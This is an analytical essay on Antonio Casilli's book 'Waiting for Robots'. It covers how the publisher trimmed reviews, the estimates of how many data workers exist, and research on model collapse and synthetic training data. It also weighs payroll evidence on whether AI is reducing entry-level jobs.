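The University of Chicago Press promotes the book with an extract from the Kirkus review that leaves out the reviewer's reservation. The extract opens with "Disturbing", taken from the phrase "a disturbing look". It then skips from the mention of Casilli's extensive research to the closing praise, omitting the remark that the digital income would be difficult to implement. The press also cut "In any case" from the start of the next sentence, where it had signaled that the reviewer was setting a doubt aside.

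The press also shortened the reviews by Publishers Weekly, Gardiner and Fagan, but these contained no criticism to remove. One omitted reservation in four reviews is a minor problem, but it is a reason for caution about the extracts from *Science*, Coyle and *Choice*, all of which may also omit criticism. Coyle's extract has two gaps, and the praise in its last sentence, "a lot of food for thought", could easily have followed an objection. The *Jacobin* extract describes Casilli as one of AI's sharpest critics but does not mention his book, so it may come from an article about AI rather than a review.

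The publisher and Casilli give different versions of a four-sentence quotation from Robinson's *Nature* notice. In the publisher's version, Robinson mentions the book's "blunt subtitle, the Hired Hands of Automation". Casilli's version has "Hidden Hands", a mistake he also made in his release announcement.

Endorsements differ from reviews because publishers usually request them before a book comes out and print only favorable ones. Four academics endorsed the English edition. Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics praised Casilli's "remarkable range of international fieldwork", and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale liked how Casilli grounds the argument in the stories of drivers and microworkers. Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist at Harvard, considered the book one of the most perceptive recent accounts of AI. Scholz compared its survey of digital labor to Herman Melville's chronicles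 of whaling, but he is not a neutral judge, because he came up with the idea of platform cooperatives, which Casilli favors. Still, all four know the field, and Couldry's praise for the fieldwork is more informative than general praise of the book's importance.

*Nature* included Robinson's notice among its "top science picks". Casilli described coverage in *Science* and *Nature* in consecutive months as "unprecedented" for a book on the sociology of the work behind AI, but he gave no comparison with other books. Casilli (2025) reports in *My Book ‘Waiting for Robots’ Honored by the New York Public Library* that the library made it book of the day on 28 September 2025. The library wrote in a one-line post that AI still relies on human labor, "even yours", which is close to the publisher's description of technologies that exploit human labor, "even ours". The selection probably brought the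 book to people who do not read *Science* or *Choice*, but it is not an independent assessment of the argument.

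## Casilli's case in English and the evidence since publication

In talks and interviews since January 2025, Casilli has repeated the book's forecast to English-speaking audiences without softening it. He told Arets in May 2025 that "data work will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI." The evidence up to December 2026 mostly supports him, although the work is moving towards better-qualified people. The same evidence gives much less support to a conclusion some readers draw from the forecast, that AI will not replace workers.

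### What Casilli told his audiences

In *New Books Network Podcast*, Casilli (2025) says he described on the show how he conducts his studies and collects his data. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, he said his team had interviewed more than 4,000 data workers in over 30 countries. At one company in Madagascar, workers earned sugar, rice and beans by performing tasks on a platform, and a display at the entrance showed how much food each level of performance would bring.

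*My Conversation With Moira Weigel at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center*, Casilli's summary of his talk on migration, describes AI companies as gatekeepers that take labor from low-income countries while keeping the workers physically out of the rich countries they serve. A data worker in Madagascar can serve a French client without a French visa or a French wage. Casilli told Arets that this trade follows colonial patterns, with French companies sending work to French-speaking Africa. But many of these workers could not have emigrated anyway, and for them the choice may be between data work and something worse at home. Casilli told Democracy Now! that Venezuelans found the work appealing because it paid a few dollars while their currency was losing value by the day.

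At Yale in February 2025, Casilli spoke about the "Godot Effect". The talk's abstract, which Posada sent to a mailing list in *Book Talk*, describes this as the recurring promise of complete automation, which stays just out of reach while it hides a growing workforce. The history of failed promises is a good reason to be skeptical of the next one. It is weaker evidence about partial automation, which can put many people out of work long before anything becomes fully automatic.

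In April 2025, Casilli applied the argument to labor organizing in a webinar for the European Trade Union Institute. In *When Robots Don't Show Up* (2025), his announcement of the webinar, he argues that talk of automation divides workers and devalues what they do, and he offers organizers ways to find the scattered workforce behind AI. Nondisclosure agreements make this difficult. Casilli told Democracy Now! that companies use them to protect trade secrets and hide the workers, but also to stop workers from coordinating their answers, because that could bias the data. The worry about bias is reasonable, since repeated judgments are more informative when workers make them independently. But the agreements also keep workers from finding out that they share an employer and a grievance.

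Casilli found a new example in October 2025, when Uber announced that US drivers could label data and upload photos between rides, after a test in India. In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* (2025), he argues that the book's three types of digital labor had officially merged. He writes that it doesn't matter to platforms whether someone drives, labels or posts as long as the activity yields usable data, but that they keep the groups apart because separation confuses regulators and weakens solidarity. He warns against expecting much money from the new tasks, since his team found that labeling pays between 6 and about 120 dollars a month.

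Uber's announcement is good evidence for the continuum Casilli described in 2019, at least between driving and microwork. But he overstates the case when he writes that the only novelty is that Uber now pays for data it used to take. Photographing something for an AI company is an extra task, whereas location data is a by-product of driving. Casilli also says in the essay that drivers' data has long helped to train autonomous vehicles. Drivers may therefore be helping to build their own replacements, which is awkward for anyone who finds the book reassuring.

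### How many data workers there are

Casilli gave Arets a rough figure of 150 million data workers worldwide, citing estimates by the World Bank or Oxford. In 2026 he told Democracy Now! that there were probably 160 million in 2021 and that the number had grown since. He also said he was "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's estimates, which a speaker in his documentary *In the Belly of AI* gives as 150 to 430 million.

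His suspicion is justified. The World Bank's 2023 report (*Working Without Borders*, according to Ankers-Brailsford's *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*) estimated the extent of online gig work, including work by programmers, designers and translators who find clients on the internet. Many of these workers never train an AI system.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity, gives a much lower figure. It estimates that "likely tens of thousands" of people train the large general-purpose models, but says too little public data exists to establish the size of the workforce. This group is narrower than Casilli's, which includes people who label pictures for shops, farms and carmakers.

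If the 150 million people in the larger figure each earned 120 dollars a month from data work, their pay would total 216 billion dollars a year. That is roughly a hundred times the combined yearly revenue of Mercor and Surge AI, two of the main suppliers of training data, according to the figures in AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*. At 6 dollars a month, the total would be about 11 billion, which is easier to believe. So the 150 million can hardly be people who make a living from data work. Most must do it occasionally or do some other kind of online work.

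Casilli's evidence that the workforce is growing is also partly impressionistic, since it includes his observation that more workers are now willing to talk to his team. He is probably still right about the growth. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* (2026) also describes the workforce as expanding.

### Three claims that readers join together

Casilli and his readers tend to treat three claims as one: that AI needs human labor to be made and run, that this need will last, and that AI will therefore not replace workers. He has shown in great detail that AI needs this labor. The claim that the need will last is a forecast, and neither claim implies that AI will not replace workers.

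Suppose annotators spend 1,000 hours labeling insurance claims, and the resulting system does 100,000 hours of work that clerks used to do. The system could not exist without the annotators, but people now work 99,000 fewer hours in total. Now suppose the system still needs people, because somebody has to spend one hour checking for every ten hours of clerks' work it does. That adds 10,000 hours, so the net loss is still 89,000. The insurer would have to process almost ten times as many claims for people to work as many hours as before. Cheaper processing might create some of that demand, as happened with bank branches and cash machines, but we can't tell whether it will from the fact that AI needs annotators.

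In an August 2025 blog post, *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, Casilli writes that "AI itself doesn't replace workers." He argues that executives cut positions, then rehire the same people as insecure contractors and blame AI. He is right that managers make these decisions and should answer for them. But in the insurance example, a manager can dismiss the clerks only because the software replaces their hours of work.

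His criticism of forecasting methods is better. He told Arets that forecasters split a job into tasks and conclude that it will disappear if AI can do, say, 60 percent of them, but in practice the employee often gets new tasks. He also notes that global unemployment has not risen, though unemployment figures don't show how many people have moved to worse jobs.

Many data workers doubt that their work protects anyone's job. In a survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace themselves. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so its respondents may be unusually discontented. It also measured what they expect rather than what has happened.

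### Why the need might last

The best reason to expect lasting demand is that new tasks need new data. Companies that want robots to do physical work cannot train them well enough on text from the web. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes how robotics companies now collect data from people at work. It opens with a photograph of factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, wearing cameras on their heads to record what they do. Investment in robotics start-ups reached about 10 billion dollars a quarter in 2026. If these robots succeed, however, the recordings that show the need for human labor could also help eliminate factory jobs.

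Casilli's other reason is that people must keep adapting AI to customers' requirements and checking it for errors. Some of this work is what he calls "machine unlearning", in which workers mark material that a model should not reproduce. He told Democracy Now! that this work harms people well beyond social media, because someone who trains a surgical system or a self-driving car may have to look at operations or fatal crashes all day. Checking will probably last in medicine and law, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Elsewhere a company can check a small sample, which need not grow as fast as the output.

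People who secretly do an "automated" system's job are in a weaker position because, as AWU-CWA and TechEquity point out, they produce the data that improves that system.

Coyle expected AI to go on needing people because of model collapse. A model learns from a limited sample, which can easily miss rare things. If an expression appears in one sentence out of 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that a random sample of 1,000 sentences will not contain it. A model that learns only from a sample without the expression will not use it, and a second model that learns only from the first one's output cannot recover it. Other rare expressions disappear in the next round, and the common ones become more common.

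Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data for round *t* as a mixture:

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D_0 + λ_t p_t

Here D_0 is the human data, p_t is what the current model produces, and λ_t is the synthetic share. If λ_t is 1 in every round, no human data remains and a language model eventually produces a single outcome over and over. Errors can come from sampling, from a model too simple to represent the data, or from training that fails to find the best version of the model. Companies can speed up the decline by setting a model to give only its most probable answers, since that removes rare material before the next round.

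By 2026 researchers largely agreed that training only on synthetic data leads to collapse, but they disagreed about mixtures of synthetic and real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), by contrast, proves collapse when synthetic data replaces all real data but finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the result. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the amount of training data changes over time.

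These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. A model that stops improving with more data still works. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than the same amount of natural data would have produced, a definition that a useful model could also meet. *Dream machine* (2026), a book on the creative economy, calls the evidence on recently released models "mixed" and notes that most companies do not disclose how much synthetic text they filter out.

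Model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human-made data, but it is weak evidence that annotators will keep their income. A company can reuse its archive of human text in every round of training without paying anyone again. It will need newer text to keep up with events and slang, but people write that anyway, mostly without pay. So model collapse supports only the broadest version of Casilli's forecast, which counts such unpaid writing as labor.

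### Fewer cheap clicks, more paid experts

AI companies have found several ways to use less human labor per model. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers using a written list of principles, and its verdicts replace some human rankings. A large "teacher" model can also write training examples for a smaller one. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nvidia's tools for producing synthetic data on an industrial scale, and the company uses invented personas in training its own Nemotron models. In programming and mathematics, software can often test whether an answer is correct, so a model can practice on many problems without a human grader.

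These methods count against the idea that better AI must always need more annotation. But people still have to write the principles and design the tests, and a model that grades other models can pass on its own mistakes. A company might also spend the savings on harder data that only people can supply.

That seems to be happening. AI for Social Impact reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, reached a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue in April 2026 and pays its more than 30,000 contractors a total of over 2 million dollars a day. That is roughly 67 dollars per contractor per day, so the average contractor earns more in two days than the highest monthly pay Casilli's team found for labeling. Pay probably varies widely among contractors, and many may not work every day.

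Casilli disputes that experts are taking over data work. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), he examines Scale AI, a data annotation company in which Meta had just invested more than 14 billion dollars. According to leaked documents he cites, Scale hired many people for its "expert" programs without proper vetting. He also cites a year-long investigation by the news organization Africa Uncensored, which found that well-qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. His comparison of the deal to a Ponzi scheme goes too far, since the events he lists show overselling and bad management rather than payments to old investors from new ones. Scale's failure to deliver experts is also weak evidence that its customers did not want them, since by Casilli's own account Meta responded to the poor data by turning to Mercor and Surge.

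But experts can have bad working conditions too. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Julián Posada, the Yale scholar who hosted Casilli's talk, in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. His introduction mentions Posada's argument that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median wage was 15 dollars an hour, and two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, usually without pay. This evidence supports Casilli's view that platforms make work less secure, but it weakens his picture of workers whom anyone could replace.

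Data workers can also lose their jobs suddenly even if data work in general remains necessary. When Meta ended a contract with the outsourcing company Telus International in Barcelona in 2025, more than 2,000 content moderators lost their jobs, as Casilli noted when he announced a lecture on where they had gone.

### Entry-level jobs

The strongest evidence on replacement concerns young American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over, and compare employment across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

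Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

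The authors stress that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Fortune (2026) was less careful, writing of an earlier release of the figures that the technology is "eliminating the on-ramp". In October 2025, the magazine had quoted Martha Gimbel of Yale, who blamed a slowing economy, an aging population and falling immigration rather than AI (Fortune, 2025). Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, also warn that considering young workers only in terms of AI could lead to the wrong remedies.

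The payroll data give little support to some rival explanations. The result barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or leave out computer occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation matters more, halving the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. Part of the decline also reverses a hiring boom. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so the boom's reversal leaves about 17 points unexplained.

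Casilli replied to the first version of this study in August 2025, objecting that Erik Brynjolfsson runs a business that sells task-based analysis of AI, and that a question to Anthropic's chatbot Claude does not reveal the user's occupation. These are fair reasons for caution, but the 2026 version finds a similar pattern with five other measures of exposure, most of which do not rely on chatbot conversations. Casilli also suggested that the missing young people still work, but as freelancers who send invoices and so no longer appear on a payroll.

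Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they include part-time and temporary staff, and in jobs that people cannot do remotely, so outsourcing is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Neither check covers freelancers who are on nobody's payroll. The gap is much smaller in household surveys, which do include them. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. Casilli's explanation would predict this difference, but it could equally arise because large firms dominate ADP's records. He would also have to explain why companies turned young people in exposed jobs into freelancers, but not their older colleagues or young people in other jobs.

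AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes replacement more plausible than it was when Casilli revised the book. His point about jobs and tasks still applies, because a programmer also has to decide what to build and take responsibility when it breaks. But an agent that saves a senior programmer a day may also remove the reason to hire a junior one, and sociologists who interview dismissed workers would miss jobs that were never advertised.
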